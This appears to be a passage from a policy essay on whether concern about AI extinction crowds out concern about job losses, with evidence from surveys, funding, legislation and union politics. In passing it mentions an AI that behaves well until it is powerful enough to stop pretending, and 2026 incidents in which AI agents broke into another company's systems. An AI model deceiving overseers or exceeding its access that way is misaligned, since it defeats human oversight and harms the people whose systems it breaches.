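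| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of these seven ratings rose, although only the February result is clearly more than chance. If reading about extinction distracted people, the ratings should have fallen. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale. In June, people in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Job losses were among their most pressing concerns, along with bias and misinformation.

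The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, but the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the June effect, which rules out a fall as large as May's. That is a better reason to dismiss the May result than its adjusted P-value of 0.051, which narrowly misses the 0.05 threshold but is almost the same evidence as 0.049 would have been.

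The two experiments differed, however. Half the people in May were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas people in June rated them all. Right after reading about human extinction, some people may think a biased hiring tool matters less, but if so, the effect is small and doesn't appear consistently.

These experiments measure what people think shortly after reading five headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm nine out of ten, whereas an editor or a legislator has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans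 for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Research on climate change offers a longer test. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so a new fear should displace an old one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, tested this with Covid-19 as the new fear. They surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three hadn't changed. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", had fallen by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19.

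The evidence on whether one worry crowds out another is mixed. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes studies suggesting that recessions lowered concern about climate change in Britain and the United States. It also describes an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less if the message also mentioned Covid-19 or Russian military aggression. In the paper's own survey, conducted in Ukraine in autumn 2023, 52% of people said the war had completely changed their lives, yet 49% were worried about suffering from extreme weather linked to climate change within three years.

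The findings on recessions suggest that if AI caused a severe jobs crisis, people might worry less about its long-term dangers. The distraction hypothesis leaves out this possibility, in which competition for attention could hurt the long-term framing more than the near-term one.

Talk of extinction probably doesn't make the public worry less about jobs or other present harms. The best evidence comes from brief experiments, but even the first months of the pandemic did surprisingly little to reduce worry about something as distant as climate change, and a few speeches about superintelligence compete for attention much less than a pandemic does.

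### Public attention and the news

People may keep worrying about a problem while spending less time reading or talking about it. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As worry about Covid-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

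Social media posts show the same fall in attention. In Evensen and colleagues' data, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reports that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook fell by 80% in spring 2020. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* links more Covid-19 cases and deaths to fewer tweets about climate change. It presents this as support for a finite pool of worry, but the number of tweets measures attention better than it measures worry.

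The same difference may explain why, in a poll described in CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020), the share of Americans who named climate change as the country's most important problem fell from 5% to 2% in a few months. Unlike in the British survey of seriousness, respondents had to choose between problems, as editors do when they fill a front page or parliaments do when they set a timetable.

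When Covid-19 received more attention, climate change and terrorism received less, but the economy and unemployment received more, according to the project's earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020). The poster draws on 82,000 news articles and 17.6 million tweets. The economy and unemployment likely received more attention because the pandemic was putting people out of work, so journalists covering the pandemic ended up covering them too.

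Whether one concern about AI crowds out the other may therefore depend on whether people see the two as connected. A story about an AI agent breaking out of a laboratory might take space from one about layoffs, but a story about companies handing work and decisions to AI could cover both concerns.

There is little direct evidence on AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found Google searches for AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady after that spring's warnings about extinction. But ChatGPT was raising interest in everything about AI at the time, so searches about bias might have grown faster without those warnings. A better test would be to count news articles about AI and jobs before and after a major extinction story, such as Coxon's resignation.

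### Legislators' time

Crowding out is easy to find in conferences and committees because their agendas are fixed. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects linked to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

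But President Biden's executive order on AI, announced days before, dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement as well as the largest models. Arvind Narayanan had once accepted the distraction argument, but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

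Counts of American state bills also give little evidence that concern about extinction has taken over the agenda. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, tracked 210 bills from 42 states in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. They classed 9.6% as employment bills, 5.4% as AI safety bills and 2.9% as bills about frontier or foundation models. There were slightly more employment bills than safety and frontier or foundation model bills combined, even though the count excludes state spending on workforce training.

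In 2026 state legislatures were mostly busy with chatbots, data centres and consumer protection, so concern about extinction can hardly have crowded out unemployment there. Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states had enacted 109 AI laws and 28 laws on data centres by 1 July. The most active area was companion chatbots, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. Illinois was the only state about to add a frontier law to those California and New York had passed the year before. Job loss doesn't feature in any of the eight trends Brennen describes.

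Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared in 2026, most visibly in Colorado, where legislators cut back the law they had passed in 2024. Crawford and Calo's original complaint was about biased software, but political opposition explains the decline better than distraction does. Gluck and colleagues describe opposition from industry and free-market groups, who said such laws would hold back innovation. Brennen suggests that President Trump also influenced what states passed, with an order in December 2025 that threatened many state AI laws but spared those on child safety and data centres.

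One legislature can also work on several of these problems in a single session. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes bills that California's legislature passed in 2026 on independent audits, chatbots and employment. The "No Robo Bosses Act" would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. It wouldn't help the 300 support workers if a human manager decided to replace them with AI agents, so a count of "employment" bills overstates how much attention legislators give to displacement.

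The clearest case of extinction risk dominating politics came in Washington in September 2026, when a debate over slowing frontier AI dominated technology policy, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The attention didn't produce a law, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Wyden still introduced his bill on unemployment benefits in October, but we can't tell whether he would have introduced it earlier, or found more support, without that debate.

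Extinction and jobs compete for places on a particular agenda, but there is no sign that either has generally pushed the other out of lawmaking. Bills are an imperfect measure because a legislator can introduce one quickly and then do no further work on it. The hours that committees spend on hearings about each subject would be a better measure of how legislators divide their time.

### Money

The evidence on funding is older and covers only a few organisations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which is also concerned with present harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised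 more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

Extinction was in the news throughout those months, so the coverage clearly didn't cause an immediate collapse in funding for other work. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have begun before the extinction statement. None of the grants shows what happened to unions or advice centres for unemployed people. RAISE US had more than $500 million for education and training in 2026, which shows that donors, including companies whose leaders signed the statement, will also pay for work on jobs.

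A donor who pays for work on extinction might also not have given the money to workers otherwise. Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety with mosquito nets, not with retraining in Pennsylvania. If other longtermist donors think the same way, work on extinction takes money from global health more than from displaced workers. That loss would still matter, but it differs from the one the distraction hypothesis describes.

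So far, nothing suggests that concern about extinction has reduced funding for near-term work. To find out whether that funding would have grown faster without that concern, researchers would need to compare donors who took up existential risk with similar donors who didn't.

### Research talent

A researcher can't spend the same hour on two projects, but how much one subject loses to the other depends on what the researcher would otherwise have studied. A labour economist who works with payroll records probably wouldn't otherwise have become an expert on controlling superintelligence. But a computer scientist who tests AI agents might otherwise have studied the software that sets warehouse workers' pace, in which case that time is lost to research on workers.

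Hazra and colleagues complain that AI safety researchers neglect the future of work, but that doesn't show that concern about humanity's future crowds out concern about livelihoods, because those researchers may never have planned to study work. Some researchers' work is also useful for both concerns. For example, people worried about human disempowerment also use Korinek's models of how advanced AI affects wages.

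Claims of distraction have less evidence for research talent than for the other three resources. A study could follow people who finished computer science doctorates before and after 2023 and count how many went into AI safety, research on AI's present harms, or AI companies. If most went to the companies, people who worry about extinction and those who worry about jobs would be losing researchers to the same employers.

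## Which framing moves the public, unions and politicians

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, but it is less clear which danger they want politicians to deal with first. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). People could say "too fast" because they fear for their jobs, fear for humanity or dislike chatbots in schools. A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 asked about human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten it (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

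For comparison, 66% of people surveyed in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't show that survival is the bigger worry, because the jobs question was about what people expected, the survival question was about how concerned they were, and the surveys took place two years apart. People can also tell a pollster they are concerned without having to do anything about it.

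### Three experiments in persuasion

Of three recent experiments that tested how people respond to different messages, only one compared jobs with extinction, and campaigners ran it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, worked with the Seismic Foundation and the campaign agency Blue State to test messages on 1,063 people. They report in *From catastrophic to concrete* that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

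They suggest that talk of extinction fails to get people to act because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast something grows if it keeps doubling, and hear nothing about their own lives.

The three organisations want governments to act on AI's risks, and they recommend appealing to everyday worries to create "policy demand" for action. They had a thesis to confirm, though it is plausible. How well a message mobilises people also doesn't show which danger is greater. Someone concerned mainly about extinction could accept the result and talk about jobs more often.

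The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether it matters how soon people think their jobs are at risk. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI that could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively. The fourth read no forecast.

Support for a universal basic income, for limits on automation and for job retraining hardly changed. Accounts differ on how the forecasts affected people's worries. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports in one passage that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly. The study's abstract, printed in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), is more reliable. It reports that shorter timelines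 generally didn't increase concern about job loss, but that the three groups that read a forecast were together more concerned than the group that didn't. This conflicts with the first passage but is consistent with the second if every forecast raised worry a little and only the 2060 group's increase was statistically significant. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable.

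So hearing about job-replacing AI made people slightly more worried, and hearing that it was close didn't worry them further. It is less certain that policy views were unaffected. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a shift of less than about six percentage points in support for a policy could easily be mistaken for chance.

Battiston and colleagues had a much larger sample, of 11,418 people, and could detect smaller effects. Some people read nothing, while others read one of three invented speeches by a politician. The optimistic speech promised new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Everyone then answered whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and could choose one of three matching petitions on the website Change.org.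 The first row of this table shows the answers of people who read no speech, and the others show changes from it in percentage points:

| Speech | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic speech also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses in their reasons. This is good evidence that talk of job losses makes people want the government to do something. But the speech didn't make them more willing to sign anything, and support for redistribution rose by similar amounts after all three speeches. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

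The researchers conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation. That fits the results for the optimistic and balanced speeches, but the pessimistic speech, which is the closest to what a union leader might say, had no significant effect. Stated intentions were also a poor guide to action. Across the whole sample, about 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did, or one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Just over half of the signatures went to the balanced petition.

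All three speeches were about the economy, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a politician who warned of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments used headlines about extinction, but they measured beliefs and not willingness to act.

Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties had said so little about AI by 2024. Parties look for issues that divide voters, and these speeches tended to bring people with opposite views closer together. It was also unclear who would win or lose from AI, so a party couldn't tell which voters to court.

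### What moved Congress

Two years later, politicians were talking about AI a great deal, in large part because of the theme that came last in the campaigners' test. In a letter to Senate leaders during the September 2026 debate over slowing frontier AI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), attributed this attention to the summer's incidents involving AI agents and to whistleblowers' accounts. The letter called for binding safety standards on the grounds of catastrophic risk and didn't mention jobs.

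The message test and the events in Congress needn't conflict. A message test measures how ordinary people respond to a few sentences. Legislators had watched a researcher quit his job at Anthropic over the danger and had seen AI agents break into another company's systems. A warning is more persuasive from someone who has made a sacrifice to give it, and the danger is easier to imagine after an incident.

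Legislators also respond to organised groups that can help or hurt them at the next election. Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that in October the group Guardrails Action told candidates to commit to safety regulation or face "active, mobilized opposition". Such a threat works only if enough voters would act on it, so campaigners need either a cause that moves the public or allies who already have members, such as unions, which have millions.

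### Why unions disagree about data centres

Union leaders mostly frame AI as a question about workers' livelihoods now. In April 2026 Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, joined Bernie Sanders at a press conference and called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous" (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). The leaders of the car workers' union and the two big teachers' unions stood with them (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). Shuler has also called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" (National Press Club, *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*).

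Yet the most visible protests against AI have come from people who don't want a data centre near their homes, and unions haven't led the opposition. About seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, and Mills Rodrigo explains why the AFL-CIO has been reluctant to side with these opponents. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in non-residential construction. Excluding data centres, private non-residential construction spending fell by nearly 8% in the year to June.

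Data centres are a livelihood for the electricians, plumbers and carpenters who build them. In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the electricians' union has been able to take on hundreds of apprentices because of them. In March a coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI, and a month later it reached a labour agreement for a data centre campus in Michigan. Construction unions have since helped lead campaigns against state and national moratoriums on building data centres.

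Office workers' unions have the opposite interest. In August Don Slaiman, political coordinator of Local 26, argued in the *New York Times* that the public should support data centres. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* that labour must unite against them because of the technology they make possible.

Both men were defending their members' jobs. Under the near-term framing, a union judges AI by its effect on wages, and for now AI raises the wages of people who build data centres. An electrician might object that a moratorium would take away his work next month to prevent a loss that office workers may suffer in a few years. The split could narrow if construction slowed, or if AI replaced so many office workers that electricians' own families were affected.

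Unions are also divided internally. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that some leaders who have embraced AI face resistance from their own members. The American Federation of Teachers has worked with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at an event where Sanders unveiled a bill for a national moratorium on data centres, but her union doesn't support one.

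Weingarten has nevertheless taken up the warning about extinction. VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’* quotes her as saying that apocalyptic warnings about rogue AI "are no longer the stuff of science fiction". A union federation may find that position easier to hold than opposition to data centres, because a moratorium on building them sets electricians against clerks, while a rogue AI would endanger both. Their agreement might not last, because a strict limit on advanced AI could also reduce demand for data centres.

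### Campaigners and unions on one platform

By then, people who fear superintelligence and people who speak for workers had begun signing the same documents. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. They also include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign about AI's dangers to humanity, and the Seismic Foundation, one of the organisations behind the message test.

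The declaration has five headings, including "Keeping Humans in Charge" and "Avoiding Concentration of Power". On *Pro Human Declaration*, a page collecting signatures for it, campaigners accuse technology billionaires of "racing to replace humans across industries and societal roles". The word "replace" helps keep the alliance together because union members can take it to mean losing jobs, safety campaigners can take it to mean losing control, and people who see the two as one problem can take it to mean both.

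Groups from each camp have also signed letters on the other's main subject. The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode AI joined the AFL-CIO and the communications workers' union in a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, urging Congress to protect workers. Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on incomes, signed the September letter about catastrophic risk.

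The most public meeting of the two camps was the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute held in Washington on 15 September 2026. Coxon, Shuler and Weingarten were on the programme. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists speakers from Hollywood, the Catholic Church and both parties in Congress. Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same appearance he called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also wanted to slow AI down, but he called for the president to act alone because he thought Congress would take too long. Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause the next day.

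Some on the left thought the alliance was not worth making with these partners. Joseph Kishore, in the World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), accused Sanders and the union leaders of lending respectability to the far right in order to weaken opposition to Trump, but he gives no evidence that they intended this. His point about money is stronger. The Future of Life Institute started with $10 million from Elon Musk and received cryptocurrency worth some $665 million from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. If one partner pays for an alliance's meetings, it may also have more say over the alliance's demands, and the other partners could lose their influence when their aims diverge.

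The assembly launched a Pro-Human AI Coalition of more than 50 organisations. One of the coalition's tasks is to develop messages "proven to move people from concern to action", which was the purpose of the message test. The assembly also led to a campaign to freeze AI, with a national walkout on 20 October. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* included Stop the AI Race and the union National Nurses United. Activists rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters that day, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). A rally shows that people care, but a walkout puts pressure on employers only if many workers stop work, and there is no sign yet that the alliance can make that happen.

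### A proposal to turn unrest into a ban

Speakers at the assembly argued for slowing AI partly to prevent job losses. *Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) suggests letting the job losses happen and using the anger they cause to win a lasting international ban on frontier AI research.

Their paper is a reply to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who had argued that preventing AI accidents might make extinction more likely. In the philosophers' view, people won't support a ban on dangerous research until they have seen AI do harm, so each accident that safety work prevents leaves the public more complacent. Cappelen and colleagues therefore thought it might be better to allow accidents and use them to campaign for a ban.

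Sterri and Skjelbred object that it is hard to justify exposing people to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come and may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies could pass off a small accident as a fault they can fix, while a huge one might come too late for anyone to respond. There might be no warning if a dangerous AI behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

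They expect mass job loss to be harder to dismiss. In their account, rapid automation puts people out of work in many countries at once, and unions and small businesses facing ruin demand that governments stop AI from advancing further. They think a freeze meant to protect jobs would also protect humanity.

The plan works only if jobs are lost quickly. If the losses come slowly, people find work in other industries, governments calm them with small concessions, and those left behind blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", and infer that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on using AI and a basic income.

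### Whether the plan would work

One objection is that AI could become dangerous before it replaces many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will pay for better AI only if earlier versions make money, so widespread automation should come first. But in 2026 AI companies' revenue has soared and their models have begun to speed up AI research while employment has changed little, which counts against this reply.

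So far, AI also seems to be affecting jobs in a way that Sterri and Skjelbred think would not cause an uprising. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners but laying off few people. A graduate who can't find a first job has no workmates to strike with and usually no union, and may well take the rejections personally.

The accidents of 2026 served as warnings, alarming Congress without killing anyone. Campaigners used them much as Cappelen and colleagues had hoped, though nobody had to allow them on purpose. They haven't led to a ban, so neither route has worked yet.

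Anger over jobs might not lead to a ban on research. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, reading about job losses made people want the government to act but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. Losing a job is a far stronger experience than reading a speech, and might have more effect. But people who have lost their wages may ask first for money, or for a ban on using AI in their own industry, and a government can grant either without closing any laboratories. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on use alone would let research continue. The construction unions would probably oppose a freeze, at least at first. And a global ban would have to include China, which has no independent unions to demand one.

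Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the unrest could make catastrophe more likely. Unemployed specialists might help terrorists. Frightened voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, which would make it harder for countries to agree on a ban. Rising tension between countries could also make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. They want enough automation to alarm workers without causing chaos, but nobody can control a labour market that precisely.

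### Whether workers would know

Sterri and Skjelbred call their strategy "ethically dubious" but think it more acceptable than relying on accidents. They argue that it is normally permissible for firms to replace workers with machines, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

That defence doesn't fit what they propose. A firm that automates a call centre wants lower costs, and the harm to its staff is a side effect that it could reduce with severance pay. The plan depends on the harm, so anything that reduced it would make the plan less effective. The appeal to long-run benefits is also weaker if the campaign aims to stop AI from advancing, because people would already have lost their jobs and the later gains would never come.

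A man of 45 who is laid off stands to lose at least $84,000 over 20 years. Under this plan, some people who fear extinction would work to speed up his dismissal and block benefits that would help him. Others would then invite him to join a movement against AI. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that the two groups would have to keep apart, because workers wouldn't trust allies who had done nothing to prevent their losses. They leave open whether anyone could do this without the strategy becoming public and so failing. The secrecy is also a moral problem, because the organisers would be using the man for a purpose he might reject if he knew the plan.

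An alliance doesn't have to work this way. Shuler and Weingarten could see who was hosting the Pro-Human Assembly and who else was speaking, and allies can agree on a demand for different reasons. The advice to talk about jobs because extinction doesn't mobilise people falls somewhere between these two cases. It is honest if campaigners believe what they say about jobs and are open about what else they want.

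A union could test its new allies' good faith by asking them to support longer unemployment benefits, which would help displaced workers and probably make them less angry. Anyone strictly following Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy would have to hope that the benefits bill failed, because the strategy relies on that anger. The Future of Life Institute's signature on the letter about workers is a modest sign of good faith.

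## Which policies serve both aims, and where the aims conflict

People who fear extinction and people who fear layoffs can back the same bill without agreeing on which fear matters more. They can also divide money or time between the two problems. Both approaches suit some AI policies, but several proposals before lawmakers in late 2026 would help one cause at the other's expense.

### Agreeing on what to do but not why

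An incompletely theorised agreement is an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) took the idea from constitutional law and proposed that the near-term and long-term camps use it for AI policy. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one achievement of this kind of agreement.

This kind of agreement suits issues where the underlying disagreement is intractable, either because nothing will resolve it soon or because people lack the time to reason it through, and where both sides want to solve an urgent practical problem.

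The dispute over AI meets the first condition fairly well. Evidence may show within several years how fast AI replaces workers, but a parliament that votes this winter can't wait for it, and no evidence will settle how much future people should count. The second condition is harder to meet. Stix and Maas suggest four areas for cooperation: research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that authorities could use to steer what citizens think. Jobs aren't on the list, although Stix and Maas mention that automation could become more disruptive as AI improves.

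Stix and Maas assume that a united group of experts has more influence than a divided one. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals, won over officials and helped bring about a 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to shape policy. A few examples chosen in hindsight can't prove that unity works, but lawmakers can easily ignore experts who are attacking each other.

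Stix and Maas also describe three risks. One is that the agreement is brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know when they will disagree. Suppose unions and safety campaigners agree that no company may sell a new office agent until an outside auditor has passed it. If the agent passes, the campaigners have what they wanted, but the company may now sell a product that can do the union members' jobs.

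The agreement is also only a stopgap, and reaching it early may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The two sides may also agree only on a phrase. For example, a legislator can't tell what to vote for from "Keeping Humans in Charge", one of the headings in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Stix and Maas would tie any agreement to something specific, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

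People who disagree about a forecast can more easily agree on a policy that takes effect only if the forecast comes true. Senator Wyden's bill, for example, would extend unemployment benefits only if the jobless rate jumped. A senator who thinks AI will never cause mass unemployment can expect that provision to cost little, while one who fears it gets the protection. But a shortage of entry-level jobs might never raise the jobless rate enough to trigger the extension.

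### Dividing a budget

Suppose a person has 100 points of money or time to divide between two problems, and gives x points to the first and 100 − x to the second. The person gives the first problem a weight w, between 0 and 1, and the second the remaining 1 − w. Assume also that returns diminish, so that four times the effort does only twice as much good. The total value is then

w√x + (1 − w)√(100 − x).

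The best split is the one at which the last point does equal good on both problems. This happens when w/√x = (1 − w)/√(100 − x), which gives

x = 100w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

Someone who gives the first problem 70% of the weight should spend 100 × 0.49/0.58, or about 84.5 points, on it and the remaining 15.5 or so on the second. A legislator with the same weights and four eight-hour days left before an election would spend around five hours on the second problem.

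Spending everything on the first problem has a value of 7.0, the best split 7.6, and a simple 70–30 split 7.5. Giving the second problem a share therefore matters much more than finding the exact split. But if the first problem has a weight of 90%, the second should get only about 1% of the total, so someone nearly certain of their priorities has little reason to split their spending.

The rule describes how to divide everyone's combined effort. If governments and donors already put 95% of their spending on the two problems into one of them, someone who wants an 85–15 split should put all of their own money into the other.

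The example depends on diminishing returns. If each extra point does as much good as the last, it's best to spend everything on the problem given more weight. Some policies also do nothing until they reach a certain size. Inspecting half of the world's largest data centres might achieve little if a company could train a forbidden model in the other half.

Sharing a budget also fails when policies undo each other. Suppose every point spent on the first problem cancels half a point of work on the second. For the person with the 70–30 weights, the best division that still leaves some useful work on the second problem is now worth about 6.5, less than the 7.0 from spending everything on the first. People sharing a budget would then do better to stop sharing it or to find policies that don't interfere with each other.

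### Measures that could help both

**Reporting on jobs.** The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI. These reports would help people who worry about workers see where help is needed. They would also show whether companies and governments are starting to need fewer people, which is how Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence.

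These reports are weak evidence because each employer decides which job cuts count as "because of AI". A company might blame AI for ordinary job cuts to impress investors, or deny AI's role to avoid a tax on displacement. Plain counts of hires and departures by occupation would be harder to distort. Neither kind of report would help the government judge whether a model in a laboratory is dangerous.

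An outside auditor might test whether a model can escape its restrictions or help somebody make a weapon. Another might check whether the software a warehouse uses to dismiss people makes mistakes. These audits require different skills, so an audit law written to prevent catastrophes won't help warehouse workers unless it also covers the software that manages them.

A rule that companies must wait six months before selling a finished model would give researchers time to test it and workers time to prepare. But the company could still use the model in its own research during those months. Anthropic already uses its models to speed up its work. Delaying sales would therefore help call centre workers more than it would reduce the risk to human survival, and outsiders would know less about the most advanced models. To reduce the risk to survival too, the rule would have to cover use inside the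 company.

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Brakes are the most likely to reduce long-term risk as well, because they slow the technology itself, while a buffer such as unemployment pay doesn't change how it develops.

**Taxes on AI income.** In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that if wages shrink, governments could rely more on taxing what people buy. That works as long as people do most of the consuming. If AI systems eventually produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it themselves, such as to build more AI, governments would also need to tax those systems directly.

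A tax on AI companies' profits raises money but has little effect on the price of using AI, whereas a tax on each use makes replacing people more expensive. Even a tax on use may not be enough to save a job. If a support worker costs $40,000 a year and an AI agent that does the same work costs $10,000, then with a 50% tax on the agent, the employer still saves $25,000 a year by replacing the worker.

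Tax revenue could pay for benefits and keep part of the economy's output in human hands, but it wouldn't restore people's leverage over the government. Giving people AI shares in their own names would protect them better than a yearly payment that politicians can cut, though a determined government could take the shares too.

### Jobs or cash

Some measures serve workers almost exclusively, and their supporters disagree about whether a displaced worker should get a job or money. Gene Sperling, who ran the White House's National Economic Council under two presidents, wants full employment. In *On AI* (2026), he objects to a universal basic income, "AI dividends" and universal basic capital, which would give everyone shares instead of cash.

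He objects to equal payments for four reasons. They don't replace the purpose and company that people get from work. The case for them leaves out how a shortage of workers pushes up wages and gives employees bargaining power. The payments use up money that could create jobs. They are also a missed opportunity to pay people for work that society needs, such as care.

Sperling's third objection can be checked with arithmetic. If taxes on AI raised $1 trillion a year, dividing it equally among 340 million Americans would give each about $2,900, less than two months' rent for many of the people who had lost their jobs. At $80,000 for each job, including equipment and supervision, the same money would employ 12.5 million people, close to the 15 million workers Goldman Sachs thinks AI could displace.

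Sperling's historical evidence is less decisive. He cites research showing that young men who worked in the Civilian Conservation Corps during the Depression lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. This suggests the programme did them good, but it doesn't show that they gained more than they would have from the same amount in cash. Roosevelt's aides told him that cheques could be much cheaper.

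Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, points out that at any given time most Americans don't have a job, because they are children, retired, caring for somebody or out of work. Rich societies already support people in these positions through pensions, schools, health care and unemployment benefits. Bruenig argues that such programmes become easier to pay for if AI makes the economy more productive.

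Bruenig is right that a government doesn't have to invent anything to keep people out of poverty. Cash can reach them within weeks, while a job programme needs managers, sites and useful work. But his examples are children and pensioners, who aren't expected to have careers, so they are less reassuring for a 45-year-old who expected to work for another twenty years. The two approaches could also be combined, with cash first and public jobs for people who still couldn't find work months later.

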